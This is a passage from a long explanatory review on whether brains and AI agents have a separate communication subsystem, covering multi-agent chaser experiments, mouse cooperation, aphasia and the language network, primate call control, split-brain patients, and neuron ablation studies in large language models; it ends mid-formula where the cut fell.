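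The same sorting works badly for communication. A neuron that helps produce a signal would end up in the unique part if the partner ignored the signal. The behaviours most closely tied to the top shared dimension were aggressive, such as attack, and pairs that attacked more had a larger shared subspace. An attack influences the other mouse much as a shove does, and the biologists' definition of a signal excludes that kind of influence. The mix of neurons behind the shared activity also changed with what the mice were doing, whereas one would expect a subsystem to stay roughly the same from moment to moment.

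### A chaser and an explorer

The artificial agents moved around a ten-by-ten grid. The explorer tried to visit new tiles, and the chaser tried to block it by colliding with it. The chaser also earned rewards for visiting new tiles. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, and the two networks shared no parameters. Each agent received its own position and, if the other agent was within a seven-by-seven window, that agent's position too. Its only actions were moves in four directions.

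Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs this way and ten control pairs whose agents got no reward for collisions and could not see each other. The trained chasers learned to follow the explorers, and the two networks in each pair developed shared dimensions. The control agents did not follow each other, and they had almost no shared dimensions even when they could see their partners, so the shared dimensions depended on having a reason to respond to the partner.

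*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that divide up subtasks with a partner. When an agent could not influence which subtask its partner took on, its network held much less information about how good the partner was at each one, even less than the network of an agent that had only ever met one partner. In both studies, agents represented a partner when doing so helped them choose their own actions, as one would expect of goal-directed control.

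Weizhe Hong, who led the work on mice and agents with Jonathan Kao, drew a much broader conclusion in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, suggesting that they had found a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system processes social information. Some of the parallel needs no such principle. According to *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, a study of bats, coupling between two brains amplifies the activity they have in common and suppresses the difference between them. A toy version has a single number for each brain:

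$$\dot a_1 = -a_1 + c\,a_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot a_2 = -a_2 + c\,a_1 + \text{noise}$$

Each brain here is a single number, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly each brain responds to the other. The average of the two numbers fades at a rate of $1-c$ and the difference at $1+c$, so the difference stays smaller and changes faster. If the two sources of noise are independent and equally strong, the correlation between the brains is exactly $c$. These brains have no parts, yet their activity is correlated, so correlation can't by itself be evidence of a separate subsystem.

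### Removing the shared dimensions

Removing the shared activity is a better test. Zhang and colleagues took the ten strongest shared dimensions out of each chaser's activity $h$ before it chose a move:

$$h' = (I - PP^{T})\,h$$

The columns of $P$ are the ten dimensions, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves activity unchanged. The chasers then collided with explorers less often, kept them in view less of the time and stayed farther away. As a control, Zhang and colleagues removed 25 random dimensions with about as much variance, and this had no significant effect.

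To show a dissociation, the chasers would also have to explore as well as before. The outcomes listed for this experiment are all social (the number of collisions, the time with the partner in view and the distance between the agents). Zhang and colleagues counted new tiles when they compared chasers in other tests, but their methods list no such count for the removal. The chasers may therefore have lost only their ability to pursue, or they may now move badly in general.

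The random control doesn't settle this, because it matched the amount of variance removed but not how much that variance influenced movement. The action output depends on the 256 units only through four weighted sums, one for each direction. Removing random dimensions will mostly have little effect on those sums, but removing the shared dimensions may have more, since a good chaser's moves depend on where the explorer is. During training, information about the explorer built up in the activity that these sums draw on, and chasers with more of it there made more collisions. This suggests that the chasers' information about their partners was closely tied to their choice of moves.

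Counting the new tiles a chaser visits after the removal would help to separate the two possibilities. When tested with a partner that moved at random, ordinary chasers visited fewer new tiles than control agents that had never learned to chase. A chaser that had lost only its tendency to pursue the explorer might therefore visit more new tiles after the removal, while one that had lost control of its movements should visit fewer. A double dissociation would also require a second removal that reduced exploration without affecting the chase.

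Even a perfect dissociation would be evidence about social interaction, not communication, because the agents had no message channel. The chaser could use the explorer's position as a cue, but the explorer had nothing to gain from telling the chaser where it was. Shared dimensions also appeared in three further tasks, none of which gave the agents a dedicated channel. In one of them, both agents earned rewards for interacting, so shared dimensions don't require competition.

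### A test with a lone forager

Agents modelled on weakly electric fish have something closer to a signal. Real weakly electric fish emit electrical pulses both to sense their surroundings and to communicate. In *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) trained simulated fish to forage in groups, with no reward for communicating. Each agent's recurrent network controlled how it moved and turned, when it bit and when it emitted a pulse.

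One type of receptor in these agents detects only other agents' pulses, at distances of up to a metre. Without it, groups of four ate just as much, but the agents bit each other more, pulsed more often and stayed closer together. Disabling the short-range receptors reduced feeding both in groups and when an agent was alone, so it harmed foraging itself. The experiment on the chasers needed this kind of solo test.

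However, Singh and colleagues disabled receptors that they had designed, so the results don't show how functions are divided within the network behind them. They also analysed just one policy, selected from several training runs. The pulses were useful for sensing as well as signalling, since agents ate much less when they could no longer use other agents' pulses to sense nearby objects.

### Mice that have to act together

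Hong and Kao's group also studied cooperation in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Two thirsty mice sat on either side of a transparent divider with holes in it. Both received water if they poked their noses into their own ports within a set time of each other, and neither did if only one poked. The time limit fell from three seconds to 0.75 seconds over 30 daily sessions. By the end, 76% of pairs did better than chance, but pairs did much worse when the divider was opaque.

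The mice learned to approach the divider, wait for a late partner and touch noses through its holes before poking. Nose contact more than doubled over training, and the mice's movements were more synchronised just after contact. As training went on, they stopped facing each other head-on and made contact while already turned towards the ports.

Nose touching is the best candidate for a signal in the two mouse studies. A mouse might touch noses to get its partner to poke, or only to check that the partner is there. Jiang and colleagues did not test which. Blocking one mouse's view but not the other's could help distinguish these explanations, because a mouse that touches noses only to gather information should stop when it learns nothing from the contact.

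Jiang and colleagues then silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in emotion, reward and pain as well as social behaviour. The mice coordinated less well and spent less time approaching, waiting and touching noses. They still poked at about the same rate, travelled as far in an open arena and preferred another mouse to an empty cup. Silencing the region with light for one second reduced success when done just before a poke, but not just after.

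This is a dissociation, which the chaser experiment lacks, but it goes in only one direction. The spared abilities, such as walking around an arena, were also much easier than the impaired one, which required a split-second decision about whether to hold back. A fairer comparison would test whether silencing also impairs a lone mouse that has to poke within 0.75 seconds of an unpredictable light. If it did, the region would look more like a part for timing actions than a part for dealing with partners. The region also has a role in pain and reward, which already makes it a poor fit for a communication subsystem.

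### Units for holding back and going ahead

Jiang and colleagues also trained pairs of agents on a grid version of the task. Each agent had a 256-unit network and could see its partner's position. The pair had to poke within two steps of each other. The agents learned to wait by pausing or backing up when their partner was far from its port.

Some units became active when an agent was near its port and its partner was not ("hold" units), and others when both were close ("proceed" units). Removing either kind reduced the number of successful trials, but in different ways:

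| Units removed | Total pokes | Pokes without the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Little change | More |
| Proceed | 73% fewer | No increase |

Removing random units had little effect, even when they carried as much variance. So these networks developed specialised units without anyone assigning their roles. But the units specialise in two different decisions about acting, and both kinds combine the agent's own position with its partner's. The collapse in poking suggests that the proceed units help drive the poke itself. Repeating the removal in the first stage of training, when an agent could earn water alone, would help test this, because an agent that had lost only its ability to use information about its partner might still poke normally there.

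A UCLA dissertation on the same task, *Learning to work with others*, describes agents with a clearer division on the receiving side. Their networks were built with two attention heads, components that each select which parts of the visual input to use. During training, one head came to focus on the partner and the other on the surroundings, without instructions to do so. These agents coped better with unfamiliar partners and places than agents with one head. The partner head picked up another agent's position and movements, which an agent would also need to avoid colliding with one that wasn't communicating.

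## Human language areas and the control of primate calls

The human language network is a better candidate for a communication subsystem than anything in these mice or agents. It is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side, that becomes active when people listen, read, speak or write. It responds very little when people do arithmetic, and some people who have lost much of it can still solve logic puzzles. Laughs, screams and monkey calls are separate in another way, because whoever produces them cannot always control them.

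### Finding the language network

The language network's exact position varies from person to person, so averaging many brains together can blur it into neighbouring areas. Researchers therefore locate it in each person separately with functional MRI, which uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate which areas are active. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova and colleagues (2020) had participants read twelve-word sentences and strings of twelve made-up words, such as "bizby" and "midaral", with each word shown for 450 milliseconds. Both conditions involve reading, so a stronger response to the sentences points to areas that process language. In *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) shortened the task by showing each word for only 200 milliseconds.

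The same brain areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, both when people understand sentences and when they produce them. They respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to made-up words, which suggests that they handle grammar as well as word meanings. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, distinguish these areas from Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which they say plan speech movements and recognise speech sounds. People thus seem to use the same linguistic knowledge to produce and understand language, unlike Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues' agents, which could send one code and read another.

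Other kinds of thinking mostly activate other areas. Reading computer code relies mainly on the multiple demand network, which is active in many difficult tasks. Reasoning about minds activates a third network. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* (Paunov et al., 2022) located this network by comparing brain activity during stories about somebody's false belief with activity during stories about a false physical record, such as an out-of-date photograph.

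In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logical reasoning with three tasks. In one, participants had to work out the rule that changed one list of numbers into another. If 5 7 becomes 7 5 7 and 6 8 becomes 8 6 8, the rule might be to copy the last number to the front. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, and in the third, they picked out the pattern that broke a rule. Kean and colleagues compared each task with a version that demanded less reasoning.

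| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% change in signal) |
|---|---|
| Sentences against made-up words | 1.55 |
| Working out a rule against applying one | 0.26 |
| Harder against easier deductions | −0.04 |
| Harder against easier patterns | 0.15 |

Only the first two differences were statistically reliable, and working out a rule produced no more activity than reading made-up words. The deduction problems activated the network strongly because people had to read them, but harder deductions did not activate it more.

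### The charge of circularity

Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, object that this method is circular, because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it responds to language. The objection applies to the claim that these areas respond to sentences, but not to the claim that they don't respond to arithmetic, because choosing areas this way doesn't guarantee that result. An area that processed both sentences and logic would be included in the network and would then respond to logic problems too.

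Researchers can also find the network without giving anyone a language task. Braga, DiNicola and colleagues (2020), in *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization*, grouped brain areas by how closely their activity rose and fell together. Only one of the resulting networks consistently responded more to sentences than to made-up words.

Drijvers and colleagues also object to averaging activity across each area, and this is harder to answer. Each area contains many measurement points, and an average near zero can hide some that become more active during logic and others that become less so. Evidence from brain damage avoids this problem because it tests whether people need these areas to reason. Drijvers and colleagues add that the stimuli bear little resemblance to everyday language, which is social and involves more than words.

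### Reasoning after severe language loss

Kean and colleagues tested two people with profound aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A. and G.S. both had extensive damage to the left hemisphere and scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. They had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

Yet S.A. solved 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither score differed significantly from those of people without aphasia. The two also completed 25 and 26 of 30 visual patterns, which put them 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above average for their ages. S.A. was 78 and had lived with the damage for more than 30 years, so other brain areas could have taken over some functions of the damaged ones, but G.S. was 50 and had lived with the damage for only about two years. Fedorenko and colleagues review cases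 of other people with severe aphasia who could do mathematics, plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believed.

The opposite pattern, impaired reasoning with spared language, also occurs. Fedorenko and colleagues point to people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, who can have intellectual disabilities but nearly typical language, and to people with brain damage who reason poorly but speak normally. Damage to the multiple demand network reduces the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Because that network supports many kinds of goal-directed behaviour, the two patterns together come close to the double dissociation expected of a communication subsystem. The match isn't exact because the tests measured reasoning, not goal-directed control as a whole.

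Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, found poor reasoning in people with severe aphasia. They argue that researchers who reached a different conclusion tested the wrong patients, because someone who has lost grammar may still know many words and use them in silent speech. A fairer test would involve people who have also lost the ability to match simple words to pictures.

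This objection seems to apply to S.A. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes a patient with the same initials, presumably the same person, who could not name a single picture aloud but did well at matching words to pictures and to synonyms. Kean and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that logic requires grammar, but weaker evidence against the idea that it requires words.

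According to the review *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, Baldo's group also found that stroke patients with worse language tended to do worse at sorting cards and completing patterns. Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas for other kinds of thinking, so a single stroke often damages both. If so, the two kinds of impairment would often occur together even if neither caused the other. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes 17 people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding. One group had almost normal cognition, another had trouble mainly with attention and recognition, and a third group had severe cognitive impairments. This is roughly what we would expect if the damage had spread to different neighbouring areas.

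### The case that language is for communicating

If people also needed the language network to think, it would not count as a communication subsystem. The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that people use language to think, and The New York Times (2024) quotes his prediction that anyone with a severe language deficit will have a severe deficit of thought. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language is mainly for communication, based on evidence from brain scans, aphasia and the structure of languages.

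Many features of languages make communication efficient. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together. In "Lana ate five apples", "Lana" is one word from "ate", "ate" is two from "apples" and "five" is one from "apples", so the distances add up to 4. In "Five Lana ate apples", they add up to 5. For a longer sentence about giving pizza to monkeys, Fedorenko and colleagues calculate a total of 13 in English word order, compared with 20 and 22 in two orders that languages rarely use.

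Chomsky has treated ambiguity as evidence that language is primarily for thought, since ambiguous signals should make communication harder. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that ambiguity saves effort, because speakers can reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. Thoughts, by contrast, don't seem ambiguous to the person who has them.

These features are good evidence that communication has shaped languages. They don't establish what the brain areas do, because people might also think in languages that conversation has shaped. The evidence from aphasia is more useful for that question.

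### Replies about language and thought

Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language", "thought" or "communication". Watumull argues that people often come to have an idea by putting it into words, and that they never say aloud most of the language they produce. But S.A. and G.S. worked out fairly complex rules despite having very little grammar, so at least some complex thoughts seem to form without it. *Language and Thought* (2025) takes the more moderate position that language makes some inferences much easier, even if no kind of thought strictly requires it.

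Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, accept that adults have specialised mechanisms for processing language but deny that this makes thought independent of language. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds, but adults who lose language after a stroke mostly keep their understanding of other minds. Language may therefore help build an ability that later works without it. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that growing up without language is harmful, but attribute the harm to missing a major source of information. They add that some of these children still learn mathematics and complex reasoning.

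Lupyan and colleagues also cite experiments in which interfering with people's use of words makes it harder for them to learn rules or focus on one feature of an object. Kean and colleagues respond that such experiments need a comparison with an equally difficult distraction that doesn't involve words, and that many of them lack one. In *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* (2023), the language areas responded no more when people sorted objects by one shared feature than when they sorted them by several.

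The two sides disagree less than they first appear to about whether agents develop a communication subsystem, because both describe an adult brain with parts specialised for language. These parts are somewhat like the separate groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found in language models. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that the parts become specialised as people gain expertise in language. If so, this would happen early, since Fedorenko and colleagues report that some areas are already selective for language by age four.

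### Separate words, shared purposes

Even in a person with a separate system for language, deciding what to say seems to depend on other networks. Kean and colleagues stress that the language network constantly interacts with knowledge and reasoning, which people need to speak and understand.

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *What does it mean to understand language?* that when we understand a sentence, the language network builds only a shallow representation of it and passes this to areas that model minds, objects and places. They note that the network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a plausible sentence about walking a dog. Choosing what to say would probably depend even more on other areas, since a speaker has to know what is true and what the listener would find useful. But the paper mostly discusses understanding, so its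 evidence supports this claim about speaking only indirectly.

The case of G.S. offers a more direct hint. G.S. had lost most of the verbal code but could still convey ideas by drawing. In the number task, G.S. drew the rules, including one for reversing a list and another for writing each number followed by its position.

Kean and colleagues cite evidence that people process facial expressions, gestures and wordless vocal sounds outside the language network, so the network is not a system for communication in general. A largely separate system seems to handle words and grammar, while the reasons for using them come from networks that also serve other purposes. This resembles the planner with a separate encoder described earlier.

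### Two routes to a call

Monkeys and other mammals share an older vocal pathway for emotional calls. It runs from areas involved in emotion through the periaqueductal grey, in the midbrain, to neurons that control the larynx, mouth and breathing. Damage to the periaqueductal grey can leave an animal mute. Monkeys still call spontaneously after losing the frontal area that corresponds to Broca's area in humans, so these calls don't depend on it.

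A newer pathway involves the frontal cortex and allows some voluntary control. In humans, the part of the motor cortex that controls the larynx also connects directly to the neurons that drive the voice. *Distinct neural networks for the volitional control of vocal and manual actions* (Gavrilov and Nieder, 2021) describes this as part of the dominant system for human speech.

Gavrilov and Nieder count a call as voluntary only if the animal makes it in response to an arbitrary cue, at the right time, and stays silent when there is no cue. They trained two rhesus macaques to grunt at a red cross or blue square, and to release a bar at a yellow ring or green square. The task switched between calling and bar release after every 25 correct responses.

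| | Calling | Releasing the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Cues answered correctly, monkey A | 38% | 100% |
| Cues answered correctly, monkey P | 55% | 100% |
| Average response time, monkey A | 2.00 s | 0.51 s |
| Average response time, monkey P | 1.64 s | 0.54 s |

Answering half the cues may not look like much control, but the monkeys almost never called without one. Gavrilov and Nieder combined the two facts in a standard measure of sensitivity:

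$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the rate of correct responses, $F$ is the rate of responses without a cue, and $z$ converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A monkey that called equally often with and without a cue would score zero. The two monkeys averaged 2.4 and 3.0 for calling, above the threshold of 1.5.

Japanese macaques show a similar difference between hand and voice. In Koda, Kunieda and Nishimura's *From hand to mouth* (2018), they quickly learned to touch a screen on cue and could still do so when the cue came unexpectedly early. They took longer to learn to call on cue, and they still had difficulty with early cues even after extensive training.

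Monkeys have even less control over which call they make. *Cognitive control of complex motor behavior in marmoset monkeys* reports that marmosets learned to call in response to arbitrary cues, and that one learned within a few months to switch between two types of call. It did worse when it had to choose between calls than when it only had to decide whether to call. Apes may be more flexible, since captive chimpanzees can produce sounds resembling "mama", according to *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution*.

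### Frontal neurons for trained calls

Gavrilov and Nieder recorded 863 neurons in the frontal cortex, mostly in the macaque counterpart of Broca's area. Of these, 202 changed their activity before a trained call and 129 before a trained hand movement. Gavrilov and Nieder conclude that calls and hand movements have largely separate networks.

The results show that many neurons respond to only one of the actions, but they don't show two separate networks. By the reported counts, 49 neurons changed their activity before both kinds of action, which is about a quarter of the call neurons and more than a third of the hand neurons. Two dedicated groups should overlap less than they would if the two properties were unrelated, but in two of the three areas they overlapped slightly more.

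Fourteen call neurons were recorded during enough spontaneous calls to allow a comparison. As a group, they became active before trained calls but not before spontaneous ones. Coudé, Ferrari and colleagues had found the same difference in two other macaques trained to make coo calls (*Neurons Controlling Voluntary Vocalization in the Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex*, 2011). At least two kinds of control can therefore produce a monkey's calls.

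However, this division is not specific to communication. Gavrilov and Nieder also examined 44 hand neurons, which became active before trained bar releases but not before spontaneous ones. For both calls and hand movements, the neurons' activity seems to depend on whether the action is cued or spontaneous.

Recordings also can't show that trained calls depend on these neurons. In lesion experiments in the 1970s, trained monkeys could still call on command after losing the counterpart of Broca's area, but damage to the anterior cingulate cortex disrupted these calls. The voluntary pathway therefore includes more than the areas Gavrilov and Nieder studied, and other areas may compensate for their loss.

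The frontal cortex is also active during untrained calls. Zhao and Wang (2023), in *Frontal cortex activity during the production of diverse social communication calls*, recorded from the frontal cortex of marmosets as they exchanged calls with other marmosets. Activity changed with all four major types of call, and the pattern differed between types. We therefore can't simply assign trained calls to the cortex and natural calls to the areas below it. These exchanges may be partly voluntary, or the cortex may track calls that other areas start. Silencing the cortex during the exchanges would help distinguish these explanations.

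### How far emotional calls escape control

Emotional calls are the clearest case so far of signals with some control independence. A frightened monkey may call without expecting the call to achieve anything. The calls still depend on what matters to the animal, since food and predators can both trigger them.

Training monkeys to call for juice shows that they can call voluntarily, but not whether they can control their natural calls. A better test would make a natural call counterproductive, for instance by removing a piece of food whenever a monkey gave a food call. A monkey that kept calling even though it understood the consequence would have little control over that call. Gavrilov and Nieder's monkeys stayed silent when they had no cue, but that is much easier in a soundproof booth than at the sight of a predator.

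If an animal can't easily produce or suppress a call at will, others also have more reason to trust it, as with Frank's blush.

### Smiling on command

Human facial expressions show a similar split between voluntary and emotional control. Gavrilov and Nieder describe voluntary facial paresis, which results from damage to pathways descending from the motor cortex. People with this condition have great difficulty smiling or frowning when a doctor asks them to, yet they do both spontaneously when they feel the corresponding emotion. Some neurological patients likewise lose voluntary control of speech but still laugh when happy, scream when frightened and groan in pain.

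In the reverse condition, emotional facial paresis, a person can smile evenly on request, but one side of the face stays still when something is funny. The two conditions are a double dissociation between two ways of controlling the same muscles.

Communication uses both the voluntary and the emotional pathways for smiling, and only the emotional pathway lies largely outside voluntary control. The division between them therefore doesn't separate communication as a whole from goal-directed control. A person who smiles to reassure a nervous guest chooses the smile for its effect and uses the voluntary pathway to produce it. The guest may also learn something from an emotional smile, but the person didn't choose it for that purpose.

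### Explanations from the speaking hemisphere

Speech can also become disconnected from the choice of an action when the brain's two hemispheres can't exchange information normally. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres. In a 1998 article, Gazzaniga explains that each hemisphere processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In the patients in the best-known experiments, only the left hemisphere could speak.

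*An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes a famous test:

1. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken's foot, and the right hemisphere saw a snow scene.
2. Both hemispheres could see a set of cards, and each chose one that matched its picture. The right hand pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel.
3. The experimenter asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel.
4. The left hemisphere had not seen the snow, but it answered anyway. The patient said that a shovel was useful for cleaning out the chicken shed.

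Gazzaniga proposes that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes sense of a person's actions, including ones it did not start. The interpreter resembles the "press secretary" Kurzban describes. If the same system works in people with intact brains, their explanations of their own actions may be less reliable than they seem.

But the surgery had separated the hemisphere that spoke from the one that acted. With an intact corpus callosum, information about the snow could have reached the left hemisphere, and the patient might have given the right explanation. The experiment shows that speech can continue without access to the cause of an action, but not how often that happens in other people.

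The left hemisphere also does more than produce speech. It recognised the chicken's foot, chose a card and moved the right hand. In *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (2016), Marinsek and Gazzaniga argue that both hemispheres remain conscious after the operation and can introspect. The patient may therefore be closer to two agents sharing a body than to one agent with a detached communication subsystem.

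The hemisphere that cannot speak can still communicate. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* discusses a test in which one hemisphere sees the word "KEY" and the other sees "RING". The patient can respond to each word, for example by selecting a matching picture, but gives no sign of having seen "key ring". Selecting a picture to answer a question looks like deliberate communication.

The shovel story can also be explained without a special interpreter. The patient had to answer a question using the left hemisphere's information, which included the chicken and the sight of a hand pointing to a shovel. Anyone with the same information might have made the same guess. Researchers could test this by showing people without brain damage the chicken's foot and a video of somebody else choosing the shovel, then asking why that person chose it. If the viewers gave the same answer with the same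 confidence, ordinary guesswork would explain much of the result, but if they said they didn't know, the patient's confidence would need a further explanation.

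## Language and reasoning circuits in large language models

The aphasia patients S.A. and G.S. could still work out rules after losing most of their grammar. Researchers can look for the same split between grammar and reasoning in a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. They can also change any neuron in the model and ask the same question again, which nobody can do with a patient. In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported that the neurons that matter most for grammar are largely different from those that matter most for arithmetic, physics or emotions. When the researchers disrupted the grammar neurons, the models reasoned almost as well as before.

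### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Each task in the study consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and need different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

To measure what one neuron contributes, a researcher could run the model on the first sentence, give that neuron the activity it had on the second, and see how far the model shifts from "are" towards "is". But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million such neurons, so a separate run for each would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

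$$s_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $L$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the alternative one. The last term is how much that preference changes when the neuron's activity changes slightly. Three invented neurons show how the score works:

| Neuron | Activity with "keys" | Activity with "key" | Effect on preference for "are" | Score |
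|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Neuron 1 detects the plural and influences the verb. Neuron 2 detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb. Neuron 3 influences the verb but responds equally to both sentences, so it scores zero even though the model may need it to process either one.

For each of 46 tasks, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. The tasks comprised eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers counted a model's results on a task only if it solved both versions of at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would solve 25%.

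### Grammar neurons and reasoning neurons

Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Overlap is the number of neurons that two tasks share, divided by the number that appear in either task's set. An overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of each task's neurons are shared, and 3.0% means about 6%. Two random sets would share only 0.1%, so the domains are far from separate.

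Han and colleagues then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the other version of the problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain | Other tasks in this domain, after ablating its neurons | Tasks in other domains, after ablating its neurons | Tasks in this domain, after ablating other domains' neurons |
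|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The language row looks like a double dissociation between language and reasoning. For social reasoning, the differences were small enough to be chance.

The average loss was 25.9 points for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points for pairs in different domains. Formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it dominates the first average. Weighting the four domains equally would lower that average to about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, which one would expect to share neurons.

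The small losses across domains are weaker evidence of separate circuits than they seem, because the ablation replaces a neuron's activity on one input with its activity on a similar input. A neuron that responds to plurals probably has almost the same activity for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16, so the swap changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to do the sum.

Han and colleagues ran a fairer test on one of the models, setting the neurons to zero and, separately, to their average activity. Ablating language neurons this way lowered scores on other language tasks by 6 to 9 points instead of about 20, and scores in other domains by 0.6 or 0.7. The separation therefore remains, but much of the original drop came from feeding the model misleading information.

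They also asked this model how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the language neurons set to zero, the answer had the physics right but contained errors such as "entangment". With the physical-reasoning neurons set to zero, the answer was grammatical but incorrectly stated that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is a single example, and it used the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. Still, the result is close to what one would expect if a separate encoder put the output of the rest of the network into words.

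### A small model and an explanation

The same analysis gave a different result for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 solved 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. It did worse than guessing on those because it usually gave the same answer for both versions. Its language tasks still separated from the other tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly from one another.

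Han and colleagues argue that shared vocabulary doesn't explain why tasks in the same domain share neurons. GPT-2 can represent words for objects and feelings, so vocabulary alone should have separated its physical tasks from its social ones, but it didn't. They also grouped the tasks by text similarity, using four different measures. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the intended domains, compared with 0.78 for grouping by neuron overlap, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

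The comparison with GPT-2 can't show that separation helps a model reason. When a model fails a task, its top-scoring neurons are not neurons for solving it, so there is little reason to expect them to form distinct groups. Repeating the analysis at several points during the training of one large model would show whether the groups appear before, at the same time as, or after the ability to do the tasks.

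Han and colleagues explain the separation with the interference argument described earlier, applied to language and reasoning instead of messages and actions. They add that interference could also arise when a trained model makes predictions. For example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may take logic to eliminate suspects, social reasoning to find a motive and physics to work out a bullet's path, and these kinds of information could garble one another if the same neurons carried them all. They did not measure how much the domains interfere during training, so the explanation remains a guess. Researchers could test it by checking whether the domains whose updates conflict most end up sharing the fewest neurons.

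### When damage to language spreads

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the method that brain researchers use to find the human language network. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the 1% of units that responded most strongly to the sentences. When they set these units to zero in ten models, the models' language ability collapsed. Mistral-7B, for instance, had continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but with these units set to zero it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Setting random units to zero did not change its original continuation.

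This damage was not selective. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, a model without these units can't understand its input and so can't do any task that comes in words. Han and colleagues looked for something different, which could explain why their findings seem to contradict this. A unit that helps process every sentence would stand out in a comparison between sentences and made-up words, but it would score zero on a minimal pair, like neuron 3 in the table above. Han and colleagues may therefore have found neurons for particular grammatical choices, while the units that process language in general also serve reasoning.

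Another possible explanation for the collapse is that the ablated units were unusually active. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out that some neurons are up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity will tend to select these neurons, and even rounding off their values can ruin a model. Random units are a poor control because they include few of these outliers. Ablating units that are just as active but have no preference for sentences would be a better control.

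AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units specialised for reasoning by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for units specialised for thinking about minds by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three of ten models, and of units for thinking about minds in only four. None of these models had more than 13 billion parameters, so we can't tell whether Han and colleagues found clearer groups because they studied larger models or because they used a different method.

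### Circuits that can do the job alone

Ablation can show that a model needs certain neurons without showing that those neurons are enough. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can do a task when everything else receives activity from the other member of a minimal pair. They measured how well a circuit does as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

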